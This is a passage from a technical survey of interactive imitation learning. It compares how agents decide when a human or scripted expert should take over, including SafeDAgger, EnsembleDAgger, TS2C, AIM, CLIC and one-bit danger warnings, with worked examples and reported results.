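Here ε is the training error, δ_pref measures how often the copied corrections differ from what the human would really do, and δ_dist measures how far the labelled states differ from those the agent visits. A longer horizon lowers δ_dist because it covers more of the agent's states. It also raises δ_pref because the human's correction fits less well the farther it is copied.

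The predictions do not need to be very accurate. In tests with a simulated expert, Cai and colleagues replaced the full simulator with a simple model of the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary. The success rate fell only from 81% to 78%. They have not tested the method on physical robots.

### Adding corrections to demonstrations

The second repair supplements demonstrations with corrections. The agent can ask the oracle to monitor and correct it for a limited period, which adds labels from states the agent would reach by itself.

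In Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues started with 250 labels from unreviewed demonstrations and added increasing numbers of labels from corrections. The F1 score on observations in the feedback improved considerably, and so did the agent's reward. In Flappy Bird, they kept 1,000 demonstration labels, and adding corrections again increased the reward.

The gains come from more than variety. In the Catcher reward test, the method also carried the correction labels forward, so the test combines both repairs. In Flappy Bird, corrections were added to a fixed set of demonstrations, which increased the total number of labels, and some of the improvement may reflect more data. The results still favour adding labels from the agent's own path over only cleaning the oracle's labels, since reviewing mismatches had made matters worse.

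### Which results to report together

An evaluation needs to report label precision, the share of 1s that mark genuinely unacceptable actions. Review raises this precision to 100% if the oracle judges correctly, yet the agent that learned from reviewed labels had the lowest reward in the Flappy Bird table.

The missing information is how many unacceptable actions the agent takes without asking. Evaluators should count these missed errors in the states the agent reaches when it acts with the predictor's help, because the oracle's demonstrations would leave out the states where reviewed labels failed. Neither this count nor the query rate means much alone, because an agent can avoid all missed errors by always asking a faultless oracle and can reach the lowest query rate by never asking.

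Reward reflects the consequences of errors and how serious they are, but in these experiments it doesn't account for the oracle's time. By reward alone, always asking was the best policy in Flappy Bird. A classification score can't replace reward, either. In Catcher with a lenient oracle, corrections had a much higher F1 than unreviewed demonstrations, but the demonstrations led to higher reward. The random oracle also improved the predictor's ranking of observations while the agent's reward fell.

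Cai and colleagues tested PPL with a real person, who controlled the car for about 2,900 of the 10,000 training steps. After this training, PPL completed 76% of test drives. Another method, Expert Intervention Learning, needed about 6,900 steps of human control and completed 1%.

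## Judging an action by the value it loses instead of its distance from the oracle's

With continuous actions such as steering angles, a designer who uses mismatch labels has to decide how far the agent's action can be from the oracle's before it counts as a mismatch. The simplest solution is a fixed threshold, but the same difference in steering angle can be harmless on an open road and fatal beside a barrier. The alternative is to ignore the distance and estimate how much worse the outcome would be with the agent's action than with the oracle's.

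### Safety as closeness to the expert

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) sets a fixed limit on the distance between the agent's action and the expert's for a car in a racing simulator. The paper extends DAgger, a training method in which the agent drives and an expert supplies the right action for every state the agent reaches. Because DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time, the extension, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that predicts when the agent will exceed the limit, and the expert takes over only then.

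If a is the agent's action and b the expert's, the deviation is

‖a − b‖².

In their experiments, Zhang and Cho compared only steering angles, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ignored the brake. They labelled a state unsafe when the deviation exceeded a threshold, τ, of 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05. They chose this value so that roughly 20% of the first training examples would count as unsafe, and did not use crashes to set it. The second network, which they call a "safety policy", is therefore a safety predictor trained on mismatch labels with a small tolerance.

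SafeDAgger's safety policy worked well as a safeguard. When it could hand control to the expert, even an agent trained only to copy recorded driving drove the test tracks without failures. The expert drove 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% in traffic. Zhang and Cho did not count how many of these takeovers were necessary, and some probably were not. Their expert was a program that changed lanes whenever it came up behind a slower car and had room. An agent that stayed behind would steer differently, so SafeDAgger would label the state unsafe. Because SafeDAgger ignores the brake, it can also label a dangerous state safe. If the expert brakes for a stationary car while the agent drives straight on, their steering angles are the same and the deviation is 0.

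Later systems use other signals too. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists safety classifiers, disagreement among several trained policies, and combined estimates of novelty and risk. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) compares states instead of actions. It uses recorded expert runs to compute a "reach-tube", a series of ellipsoids, one for each time step, that should contain the states the expert reaches. The agent keeps control as long as it stays well inside the tube, even if its actions differ from the expert's.

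This reduced how often control switched between the agent and the expert. On a simulated pendulum, TubeDAgger needed about 32 switches before the agent had learned the task, while LazyDAgger, an earlier successor to SafeDAgger, needed about 1,426, and the final rewards were equal. On a harder task with a running figure, the switches fell from 536 to 84, but the reward also fell, from about 10,200 to 9,100. In further tests on that task, tubes built from states alone led to rewards of at most about 7,300, while tubes that also included the action reached about 9,300, so the best results there still depended partly on acting like the expert.

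A tube can also raise a false alarm when the car waits behind the lorry, though later. Each ellipsoid applies to one time step, and a waiting car will soon be far behind where the expert would be. If the state includes the car's position, the car leaves the tube even though it has done nothing dangerous.

### Why one threshold produces both errors

Suppose SafeDAgger's threshold of 0.0025 applies on a wide, empty road, where a steering difference of 0.2 only moves the car to the other side of its lane. The deviation is the square of that difference, 0.04, which is sixteen times the threshold, so the system raises a false alarm. Beside a crash barrier, a steering difference of 0.04 may be enough to make the car hit the barrier, but the deviation is only 0.0016, so the system does not flag it.

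No single threshold corrects both errors. Raising it to 0.05 would remove the false alarm on the empty road but allow differences of up to 0.22 beside the barrier. Lowering it to 0.001 would flag the dangerous action but add many more false alarms on the open road.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) make this criticism of SafeDAgger in *EnsembleDAgger*. They argue that the permitted deviation should shrink as the agent approaches an unsafe state. Because the agent doesn't know which states are unsafe, they train several networks on the same examples and use the variation in the networks' proposed actions, which they call doubt, as a proxy for danger. The agent may act only if its deviation from the expert and its doubt are each below their own threshold. They reason that experts keep away from danger, so a state unlike any in the expert's data is more likely to be near it.

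Menda and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pendulum and set both conditions to let the agent act in the same share of states. The doubt condition permitted states close to the training data. The distance condition permitted states scattered widely, wherever the agent's learned function happened to cross the expert's, and many of these were dangerous. In a simulated running task, the doubt condition also produced better agents for the same loss of performance during training. That task had no strict definition of safety, so this result concerns reward.

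The additional condition reduces misses but can't remove false alarms, because it can only block more of the agent's actions. An agent that waits behind the lorry still fails the distance test, however familiar the road is. Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert mostly favours one action in each state, which excludes an expert who sometimes overtakes and sometimes waits. They acknowledge that their method conflates safety with familiarity. If the expert's route always runs close to danger, for example over a narrow bridge, the agent will be familiar with dangerous states.

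### Comparing consequences

Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C) replaces the distance test with an estimate of lost reward. Xue, Peng and colleagues designed it for oracles that are not very good at the task (*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, 2023). The oracle, which they call the teacher, has a fixed policy π_t, while the agent's policy π_s improves with training. At each step both propose an action, and an intervention rule decides which of them controls the car.

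They first analyse a rule based on actions. The teacher takes over if

E_{a∼π_t}[log π_s(a|s)] < ε.

The left side is the average logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the teacher's actions. Suppose the teacher always follows a slow car, while the agent would follow it only 10% of the time and overtake otherwise. The logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3. If ε is −1.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 20%, the teacher takes over. (The paper describes ε as positive, but with a finite set of actions that would make the teacher intervene in every state, because the logarithm of a probability is never above 0.)

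Xue and colleagues show what is wrong with the rule through an example in which a cautious teacher would stay behind a slow vehicle and the agent would pass it. The teacher takes over whenever the agent starts to pull out, so the car never overtakes, even when overtaking is safe and the agent would do it well.

Under their alternative, the teacher takes over if

V(s) − E_{a∼π_s}[Q(s,a)] > ε.

V(s) is the expected return, or total reward, if the teacher controls the car from state s onward. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in that state and the teacher controls the car afterwards. The difference, V(s) − Q(s,a), is a value loss like the one in the blind-spot experiments, except that it compares the agent's action with what the teacher would achieve instead of with the best possible action. The tolerance is also an amount of return instead of a percentile. If overtaking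 has a higher value than following, the loss is negative and the agent may overtake.

### What the two rules guarantee

Q measures the value of taking one action and then letting the teacher take over, so small permitted losses can add up over several actions, as they did when the Catcher paddle approached the bad fruit step by step. The value-based rule does limit the total loss.

Let J be a policy's expected return from the start, and let π_b be the mixed policy that results when the agent and the teacher share control. A discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times its size. When the teacher acts, the mixed policy loses nothing relative to the teacher. When the agent acts, the rule limits the expected loss to ε. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the total loss cannot exceed ε/(1 − γ). Xue and colleagues state a slightly tighter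 version:

J(π_b) ≥ J(π_t) − (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ).

Here β is the intervention rate, weighted toward states where the two policies differ more. For γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 and β = 0.2, the mixed policy loses at most 0.8 × 0.1/0.01 = 8 units of return.

The paper's appendix restates the bound without the factor 1 − β, which gives 10 units. This larger figure is safer to rely on because losses build up in every step the agent controls, whereas β gives extra weight to states with large disagreements. If the teacher intervenes mainly in those states, β overstates the share of steps the teacher controls.

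For the action-based rule, the bound is

|J(π_b) − J(π_t)| ≤ √2(1 − β)R_max√(H − ε)/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step and H measures how varied the teacher's choices are. The theorem as printed in the preprint has the teacher's return, J(π_t), in the middle of the inequality, which would make it trivially true. The appendix proves the result for J(π_b), and *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) also states its version for the mixed policy.

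The main difference between the bounds is that the action-based one scales with 1/(1 − γ)² and the value-based one with 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100. A rule that compares only actions doesn't take their consequences into account, so the proof must allow for a difference at every step that spoils all the later rewards. The value-based rule uses values that already include each action's later consequences, so the proof only has to add up the permitted losses.

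The action-based bound may be too loose to be useful. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, so that no policy can have a return above 100. With β = 0.2 and √(H − ε) = 0.1, the bound allows the mixed policy's return to be about 1,130 below or above the teacher's. Xue and colleagues cite the upper bound as the reason a weak teacher holds the agent back, but it does not show this for numbers like these. The overtaking example and the experiments are better evidence for that claim.

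### Good, mediocre and poor teachers

In the main experiment, an agent learned to drive in the MetaDrive simulator. The reward grew with speed and distance, with 20 extra points for reaching the destination. A separate safety cost rose by 1 whenever the car crashed or left its lane. Xue and colleagues saved three teachers from different stages of training: one that performed well, one moderately and one poorly. They trained agents on 100 road scenes and tested them on 50 others.

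TS2C reached stable performance within 200,000 steps with all three teachers, and its agents eventually earned more reward than the imperfect teachers. EGPO, an earlier method with an action-based rule, did much worse with the moderate and poor teachers and stayed close to their level. So did Importance Advising, in which the teacher takes over when the best and worst of a sample of its own actions differ greatly in value. TS2C also had lower safety costs during training than both methods. The paper shows these results as curves averaged over four runs.

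The teacher's share of control fell quickly under TS2C and stayed high under EGPO. This is consistent with a value test avoiding unnecessary interventions, but it doesn't measure how many interventions were unnecessary. TS2C also subtracts 1 from the agent's reward in the step before each takeover, so the agent learns to avoid takeovers whether or not they are justified.

A more direct test changed only the intervention rule in TS2C, which performed poorly with the action-based rule. However, EGPO did best on a pendulum task with one-dimensional actions. Xue and colleagues explain that the best action there is close to the teacher's, so a distance rule does little harm.

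EGPO also did very badly with a teacher that varied its actions less. Such a teacher gives the agent's alternatives a lower probability, so it intervenes more often even if those alternatives are just as good. Mismatch labels had the same problem, as an oracle that always took the same action left some safe states with no matches.

### Lost value is not the same as danger

The value test also raises false alarms. Suppose the teacher's action is worth 50 and the tolerance is 5. Overtaking on a clear road is worth 60, so the teacher allows it. Driving into a barrier is worth −40, so the teacher stops it. Driving slowly delays the car without endangering anyone, but the teacher stops that too because it is worth 42, which is 8 less than the teacher's action.

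The value test can also accept a dangerous action if the reward is high enough. The table adds a chance of crashing to each action and compares the value test with one that accepts an action only if its chance of crashing is at most one percentage point higher than that of the teacher's action.

| Action | Expected return | Chance of a crash | Test on return | Test on crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
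| The teacher's action | 50 | 2% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Overtaking on a clear road | 60 | 2% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Overtaking before a blind bend | 56 | 10% | Allowed | Stopped |
| Driving slowly | 42 | 1% | Stopped | Allowed |
| Driving into a barrier | −40 | 100% | Stopped | Stopped |

Xue and colleagues account for safety by using the reward r − ηc, where r is the ordinary reward, c is the safety cost and η is the cost's weight. This does not necessarily correct either error. With η = 100 and a cost of 1 per crash, the teacher's action is worth 50 − 2 = 48. Overtaking before the bend is worth 56 − 10 = 46, which is still within the tolerance. Driving slowly is worth 42 − 1 = 41, which is still outside it.

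A weight of 400 would correct both. The teacher's action would then be worth 42, compared with 16 for overtaking before the bend and 38 for driving slowly. As η grows, the combined test comes to depend almost entirely on crash risk, but a designer who doesn't already know which actions are dangerous can't easily tell when the weight is high enough.

The guarantee for the combined reward has the same weakness. If C is the expected total safety cost, then

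C(π_b) ≤ C(π_t) + (1 − β)ε/(η(1 − γ)) + (J(π_b) − J(π_t))/η.

The last term raises the bound on expected crashes if the mixed policy earns more reward than the teacher. With the earlier figures and η = 100, the middle term is 0.08. If the mixed policy earns 20 more reward than the teacher, the last term is 0.2, so the bound allows up to 0.28 more expected crashes than the teacher's.

The way to separate lost value from danger is to learn each separately and give each its own limit. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a standard framework for this, an agent maximises reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. But a bound on return doesn't show that the agent meets the limit on cost. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* bounds its mixed policy's return but acknowledges that this analysis doesn't formally guarantee that the policy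 meets the safety constraints.

Which quantity to test depends on the oracle's standard. Return suits the dispatcher who wants the fastest journey, and crash risk suits the examiner who cares only about collisions.

Both tests also measure the agent relative to the teacher. If a poor teacher would crash 30% of the time, the test on crash risk allows the agent a risk of up to 31%. TS2C can help an agent outperform a poor teacher, but its lower bound guarantees only that the mixed policy won't do much worse than the teacher would alone.

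### Learning values where the teacher never goes

A value test depends on accurate value estimates, but these tend to be least accurate for dangerous actions, where they matter most. The teacher's driving shows what happens when it follows the road, but a competent teacher rarely swerves towards a barrier, so its driving provides little data for estimating values like the −40 in the example.

TS2C collects 50,000 steps of the teacher's driving before the agent takes part, adding random noise to the teacher's actions so that the car reaches a wider range of states. It then trains ten value networks on the same data. The teacher takes over if the average estimated loss in value exceeds a tolerance, or if the ten networks' estimates for the agent's actions vary too much. Xue and colleagues treat high variation as a sign that the agent has entered an unknown region.

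The second condition prevents the agent from relying on a guess, but it may bring back some of the false alarms that the value test was meant to remove. A teacher that never overtakes provides almost no data about overtaking, except what the noise happens to produce. The networks may disagree about overtaking because it is unfamiliar, in which case the teacher will stop the agent for acting differently. How often this happens depends on how well the networks generalise. In the experiments, changing the limit on disagreement had little effect, but using several networks instead of one was important.

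The problem is easier when actions can be tried repeatedly with little harm. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026) describes a distance rule for training language models, in which a teacher model takes over the writing when its disagreement with the student model passes a threshold. But *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) points out that differences between individual words may be only a matter of wording. It instead compares whole steps of reasoning by their effect on the final reward, which it estimates by having the student finish the task many times from the same point, both after its own step and after the teacher's. A car can't repeat an attempt from the same moment, and it may crash if the attempt fails.

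Such an estimate also depends on the policy followed afterward. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of tool-using software agents, estimates the benefit of intervening once and then letting the agent follow its original policy. Repeated interventions would break that assumption, so the controller permanently returns control to the agent after proposing the same intervention three times in a row.

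### Substitutes for a reward

TS2C needs a reward signal, which Xue and colleagues name as its main limitation. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) avoids this limitation for robot arms by using a general-purpose model to estimate progress on the task. The expert takes over when a test on this estimated reward triggers, regardless of the distance between the two actions. But progress, like action distance, is not a measure of safety, so the test could trigger when a robot is working safely but slowly.

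AIM, the method in which an agent learns when to ask for help, has no access to the task reward. Its score for when to ask is a substitute, which Cai and colleagues call a proxy Q-function. If b is the expert's action and a the agent's, training minimises the average of

(Q(s,b) + 1)² + f(a,b)(Q(s,a) − 1)²,

where f(a,b) is 1 if ‖a − b‖² exceeds a tolerance and 0 otherwise. The expert's actions thus score near −1, and clearly different ones near 1. The tolerance is the average squared difference between the agent's and the expert's actions in the data, so nobody has to set it by hand.

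The proxy has the form of a value function but contains no information about outcomes. A score of 1 means that the agent's action differed from the expert's by more than a set tolerance. The method borrows a way of looking ahead from value learning. A further training step moves each score towards γ times the highest score available in the next state. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps before one with a score of 1 can receive a score of about 0.90, so the agent can ask for help before the disagreement arises.

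The agent asks when its score is above the 95th percentile of scores in its own driving data. Like the percentile cutoff in the blind-spot experiments, this threshold ranks cases without measuring how serious they are.

The table gives the results in MetaDrive after at most 2,000 steps of expert control. Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger both request help based on uncertainty.

| Method | Successful test drives | Share of training steps under expert control |
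|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 24% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 60% | 55% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 58% | 21% |
| The expert itself | 84% | Not applicable |

AIM's agent performed nearly as well as the expert. It used about the same share of expert control as Thrifty-DAgger but learned much more from it. In a simple grid world where the agent had to find its way through several rooms, AIM succeeded in 63% of tests with about 400 steps of expert control, while Thrifty-DAgger succeeded in 42% with 2,000. Without the training step that looks ahead, AIM's success rate in MetaDrive fell from 82% to 57%.

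These figures do not show that the agent's differences from the expert were dangerous. Cai and colleagues defined "safety-critical" states as those in which the expert braked suddenly or turned sharply, then measured how often the agent's action differed from the expert's in those states. The experts were trained networks, not people, and each had one policy for the agent to match.

AIM also uses distance to decide when the expert should hand back control. If the expert has begun to overtake the lorry but the agent would still stay behind it, the expert keeps driving until their actions agree again. That may not happen until the car is past the lorry, even though the agent could have driven safely throughout.

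## Asking the oracle which actions it accepts

Action distance and value loss are both substitutes for a judgement that the oracle could give directly. If the expert overtook the lorry and the car would have waited, the expert can say whether waiting would have been acceptable, and that answer determines the label. Asking takes up the expert's time, so most of the methods below try to learn more from each answer or to need fewer answers.

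### Reviewing only the mismatches

Suppose the agent compares its actions with the oracle's in 1,000 fully observed states and finds 300 mismatches. If the oracle always acts acceptably, the 700 matches need no review, because the agent took the same acceptable action. The oracle then judges only the agent's 300 mismatched actions instead of all 1,000, and every label is correct. With continuous actions, only exact matches can skip review, since a near match may still be dangerous.

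Reviewing a sample of the mismatches is enough to estimate how noisy the labels are. If the oracle reviews 50 of the 300 mismatches, chosen at random, and finds 10 real errors, then an estimated 20% of the mismatches are real errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. All the errors are among the mismatches, which make up 30% of the states, so the agent acts unacceptably in about 6% of all states (0.3 × 0.2), or between 3% and 10% given the uncertainty.

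The same sample gives an estimate of f, the chance of a mismatch when the agent's action is acceptable. Harmless mismatches occur in 24% of all states, and the agent's action is acceptable in 94%, so f is about 26%. The statistical corrections for label noise depend on f, and counting mismatches is not enough to estimate it.

The comparison with the oracle's actions makes the estimate from these 50 reviews more precise. If the oracle had instead reviewed 50 states drawn from all 1,000, it would have found about three errors, and the interval for the share of unsafe states would run from about 2% to 16%.

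The error rate can help a designer set the predictor's alarm threshold, but it doesn't show which labels to change. The sample identifies 10 errors, and about 50 more remain among the 250 unreviewed mismatches. To find them, the oracle must either review everything or look for a pattern. If 15 of the 50 reviewed mismatches happened near road junctions and included 9 of the 10 errors, the error rate is 60% near junctions and about 3% elsewhere. Reviewing the 75 or so remaining junction cases would probably find about 45 of the 50 missing errors. These extra cases are not a random sample, so adding them to the first 50 without adjustment would make the agent look far more dangerous than it is.

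If the oracle can be wrong, some of the matches need checking too. If a second expert reviews 50 random matches and finds no errors, the true error rate among matches could still be as high as 6%, which would mean about 40 missed errors in 700 matches. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 reviews with no errors found.

Review also can't add states to the data, because it labels only the states the oracle visited. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave this as the main reason reviewed demonstrations did poorly under a lenient oracle.

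### An oracle that accepts several actions

A reviewed label covers only one action. If the agent's policy changes during training, the label no longer applies and someone has to ask the oracle again. An oracle that lists every acceptable action in a state avoids this, because the agent can check any later choice in that state against the same list.

An early and clear case comes from dependency parsing, a language-processing task in which a program works out the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. Goldberg and Nivre (2012), in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, studied a parser that reads from left to right, keeping some words on a stack and the rest in a queue. At each step it can link the top word of the stack to the next word in the queue, in either direction, remove a finished word from the stack, or move the next word from the queue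 onto the stack.

For the sentence "He wrote her a letter", the parser first links "He", "wrote" and "her". It can then either remove "her" from the stack or move "a" onto it. Both choices lead to the correct analysis, but the standard training oracle always prescribes the second. If the parser removes "her", training adjusts it as if it had made a mistake.

Goldberg and Nivre replaced this oracle with one that answers yes or no for each possible step. They define the loss of an analysis as the number of correct links it lacks. The cost of a step t is

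(lowest loss still reachable after t) − (lowest loss reachable before t),

and the oracle accepts every step with a cost of 0. At least one step always qualifies. In the example, removing "her" and moving "a" both have a cost of 0, so the oracle accepts both.

This strict oracle handles ties correctly and also gives sensible answers after a mistake. If the parser wrongly moves "her" onto the stack without linking it to "wrote", that link is lost for good. The standard oracle's rules then lead to an analysis missing three correct links, although the parser could still reach an analysis missing only that link. On the way to the better analysis, the parser links "her" to "letter", which is grammatically wrong. The new oracle accepts this step because it doesn't rule out any correct link the parser could still have made.

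Parsers trained with the new oracle scored over 1.2 percentage points higher on average at assigning the correct links and labels, and almost 3 points higher on some data sets. The gain comes from the combination of accepting every zero-cost step during training and including situations that follow the parser's own mistakes.

Goldberg and Nivre could build an oracle that lists every acceptable action because every training sentence came with a correct analysis, and a short calculation shows which links each parsing step rules out. A person supervising a robot has no such calculation and can't list every acceptable steering angle.

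### Inferring a set from a correction

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, infer a set of actions from an ordinary correction, using a method called Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections (CLIC). When the robot takes an action a that the human considers suboptimal, the human supplies another action, b. Most training methods treat b as the only right answer. CLIC instead constructs a "desired action set", which must contain b, exclude a, and include at least one optimal action. The set may also include suboptimal actions.

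When the human shows the full action the robot should have taken, CLIC uses a ball around that action. An action u belongs to the set if

‖u − b‖ ≤ (1 − ε)‖a − b‖,

where ε is a setting between 0 and 1. As ε approaches 1, the set shrinks to the single action b. Suppose ε is 0.5, the robot steers at 0.75 and the human corrects this to 0.15. The distance between them is 0.6, so the radius is 0.3 and the set runs from −0.15 to 0.45. A large correction produces a large set, because the human has ruled out an action far away and said little about those close to b.

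Sometimes the human can only indicate a direction, such as "further left". The ball doesn't suit this kind of feedback, so CLIC starts from all actions closer to the human's action b than to the robot's action a. It then narrows this region to a cone that points from a towards b. One setting controls the cone's width and another controls where it begins.

Further corrections narrow the set. If the robot later steers at 0.4 in the same state and the human corrects it to 0, the second set runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The two sets overlap from −0.15 to 0.2, a range that contains both of the human's actions. Li and colleagues prove that, with enough corrections, the overlap at a given state contains only optimal actions. The proof assumes that the robot always has some chance of choosing actions inside the overlap, that the human has some chance of correcting any suboptimal action, and that every set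 contains at least one optimal action.

Overlaps fail when the good actions form separate groups. A robot heading straight for a post can pass it on the left or the right. If the human steers to −0.6 once and to 0.6 another time, the sets run from −0.9 to −0.3 and from 0.3 to 0.9, which don't overlap. CLIC therefore doesn't store overlaps in practice. It trains a policy that can give high probability to several separate regions, and relies on the network to generalize between similar states.

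### What exact targets do to valid alternatives

The policy is a network that assigns each action an energy, E(s,u). Its probability of choosing u is proportional to e^(−E(s,u)), so low energy means high probability. Implicit Behavior Cloning (IBC), an earlier method for training such networks, treats the human's action as an exact target. It draws other actions u₁, u₂, … from the current policy and minimises

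−log [e^(−E(s,b)) / (e^(−E(s,b)) + Σ e^(−E(s,u_j)))].

The fraction is the human action's share of the total, so training can raise it only by lowering the shares of the other sampled actions, whether or not they are valid. Each alternative is pushed down in proportion to its current probability, so the push is strongest on a valid action that the robot already favours. Penalising valid actions for differing from the human's is the same error as action-mismatch noise, and here it changes the robot's behaviour directly.

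CLIC spreads the target over the set. For each sampled action, it multiplies the policy's current probability by a membership score, which is close to 1 well inside the set and falls smoothly towards 0 outside it. It then rescales the products to add up to 1 and trains the policy to match them by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The table gives an example with three sampled actions.

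| Action | Current probability | Membership score | CLIC's target | Exact target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's action, which the human corrected | 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| The human's action | 30% | 0.9 | 54% | 100% |
| Another valid action close to the human's | 20% | 0.9 | 36% | 0% |

Both targets move the robot away from the action the human corrected. The exact target also eliminates the valid alternative, while CLIC's target raises that alternative's probability from 20% to 36%.

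### Results with accurate and noisy corrections

Li and colleagues tested CLIC on four simulated manipulation tasks, with a scripted expert as the teacher. In the noisy condition, they added random errors to the teacher's actions, with larger errors when the teacher's action was further from the robot's. The table gives success rates, averaged over three runs, for the version of CLIC that uses balls, IBC, and Diffusion Policy, a strong method that also learns from exact targets.

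| Task | CLIC: accurate | CLIC: noisy | Diffusion Policy: accurate | Diffusion Policy: noisy | IBC: accurate | IBC: noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 95.5% | 96.0% | 91.5% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 73.5% |
| Square | 96.0% | 85.5% | 95.3% | 0% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Pick-Can | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 7.0% |
| TwoArm-Lift | 99.0% | 94.5% | 99.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With accurate corrections, CLIC and Diffusion Policy performed about equally well, so the looser target did not noticeably hurt performance. With noisy corrections, Diffusion Policy failed completely on two of the four tasks, while CLIC succeeded in at least 85% of attempts on every task. A version of Diffusion Policy designed for corrupted data did much better than the original, with success rates of 48% to 95%, but still did worse than CLIC on every task.

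A target can also be too loose. One method in the comparison required only that the human's action be more probable than the robot's. Almost any distribution over the remaining actions satisfies that requirement, so even with accurate corrections the method succeeded in 44% of attempts on Push-T and in none on the other three tasks.

The set must also suit the type of feedback. When the teacher indicated only a direction, CLIC succeeded in 85% to 98% of attempts with cones but never with balls. A directional correction moves the robot's action by a small, fixed amount, so the ball around the corrected action is also small. If the right action is far away, the ball contains only bad actions, which violates the condition that every set include at least one optimal action.

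These experiments show that sets protect a robot against inaccurate corrections, but they are weaker evidence about how sets handle harmless disagreement. The scripted teacher intervened whenever its action was more than 0.2 away from the robot's, which is a mismatch rule with a fixed tolerance. If the robot chose a good action 0.3 away, the teacher corrected it and CLIC excluded it from the set. CLIC keeps valid alternatives near the teacher's action, but it still relies on the teacher to intervene only when the robot's own action is wrong.

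A safety predictor also cannot treat every action in the set as acceptable. The human endorsed only one of them, and the others are included because of their position. For a robot learning a task, a few bad actions in the set do little harm because later corrections will remove them. But a safety predictor that labelled every action in the set safe could miss a real danger.

### What demonstrations leave open

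Theoretical work shows more precisely when a learner needs to ask. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that must give one acceptable answer to each question, such as a valid proof of a theorem. Each training question comes with one correct answer out of possibly millions. The learner has a finite list, R, of candidate acceptance rules, one of which is true.

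Their learner gives each candidate rule a weight of 1 and answers each question with whatever answer has the most weight behind it. It then sees the demonstrated answer and updates the weights:

- A rule that rejects the demonstrated answer drops to 0.
- A rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own doubles in weight.
- A rule that accepts both keeps its weight.

The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct, so it doubles the weights of some rules in case it was wrong. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the rules whose weights drop to 0 had at least as much weight as those whose weights double, and the total can't grow. The true rule's weight never drops to 0, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of |R|. With 1,024 candidate rules, the learner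 makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions it answers.

The main result carries this over to randomly drawn questions. If every demonstration is correct, then after m of them the learner's error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

The bound does not depend on how many answers are correct. Joshi and colleagues also show that the usual approach, which fits a model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, can fail here with any amount of data. Suppose one rule accepts only answer 0 and another accepts both 0 and 1. If every demonstration shows 0, both rules fit. A learner that picks the second rule may answer 1 to every new question, which is always wrong if the first rule is true.

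The successful learner avoids this by choosing answers that are acceptable under as much of the surviving weight as possible. Behind the lorry, for example, one candidate rule might accept only overtaking, while another accepts both overtaking and waiting. An expert who always overtakes never rules out either rule. The learner can overtake, which is acceptable under both, without having to determine whether waiting is acceptable. But a safety predictor has to judge whatever action its agent is about to take, which in this case is waiting.

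Even a learner allowed to copy the expert can fail to learn when there are infinitely many candidate rules. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback: the full set of correct answers, a yes or no to one proposed answer, and a single demonstrated answer. One of its examples has three possible answers. Under most candidate rules, answer 1 is correct for every question, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under one exceptional rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is.

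The learner needs to ask the oracle only once whether it accepts answer 1. If it does, the learner can always give that answer, and if it doesn't, the learner can always give answer 2. But if the learner has only demonstrations, and the demonstrator never uses answer 1, they look the same under both kinds of rule, and no number of them will make the learner reliable.

More generally, when there are finitely many possible answers and a limit on how many are correct for each question, anything that can be learned from full sets can also be learned from yes-or-no feedback, though it may take more examples. Demonstrations are weaker, and in some cases much slower. With at most two correct answers per question, there are problems in which halving the error rate takes about four times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many full sets or yes-or-no answers. This gives an agent's designers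 a reason to ask the oracle about single actions rather than have it list every action it would accept.

### One-bit danger warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests yes-or-no feedback on agents built from language models. The agent plans a series of moves and gets an unexplained warning for each dangerous one. After three attempts, the model reviews the results and rewrites a short list of rules in plain English, which guides its next three attempts. The model's weights don't change, so everything it learns is in the list.

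One of the five grid-based games contains a box that blocks the direct route to a goal. Pushing the box into a corner is irreversible and carries a penalty that the agent can't observe. After one round, the agent had written that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous but entering from the west was safe. In the last of three rounds, the median number of warnings was zero in all five games with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in four with Gemini 3 Flash. Agents that reviewed only their visible reward kept pushing the box into the corner.

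These warnings are acceptability labels. Gallego then added false warnings at safe steps, each with a fixed probability that ranged from 5% to 50% across the tests. The agent's prompt included a note that warnings might be noisy, but not the rate of false warnings.

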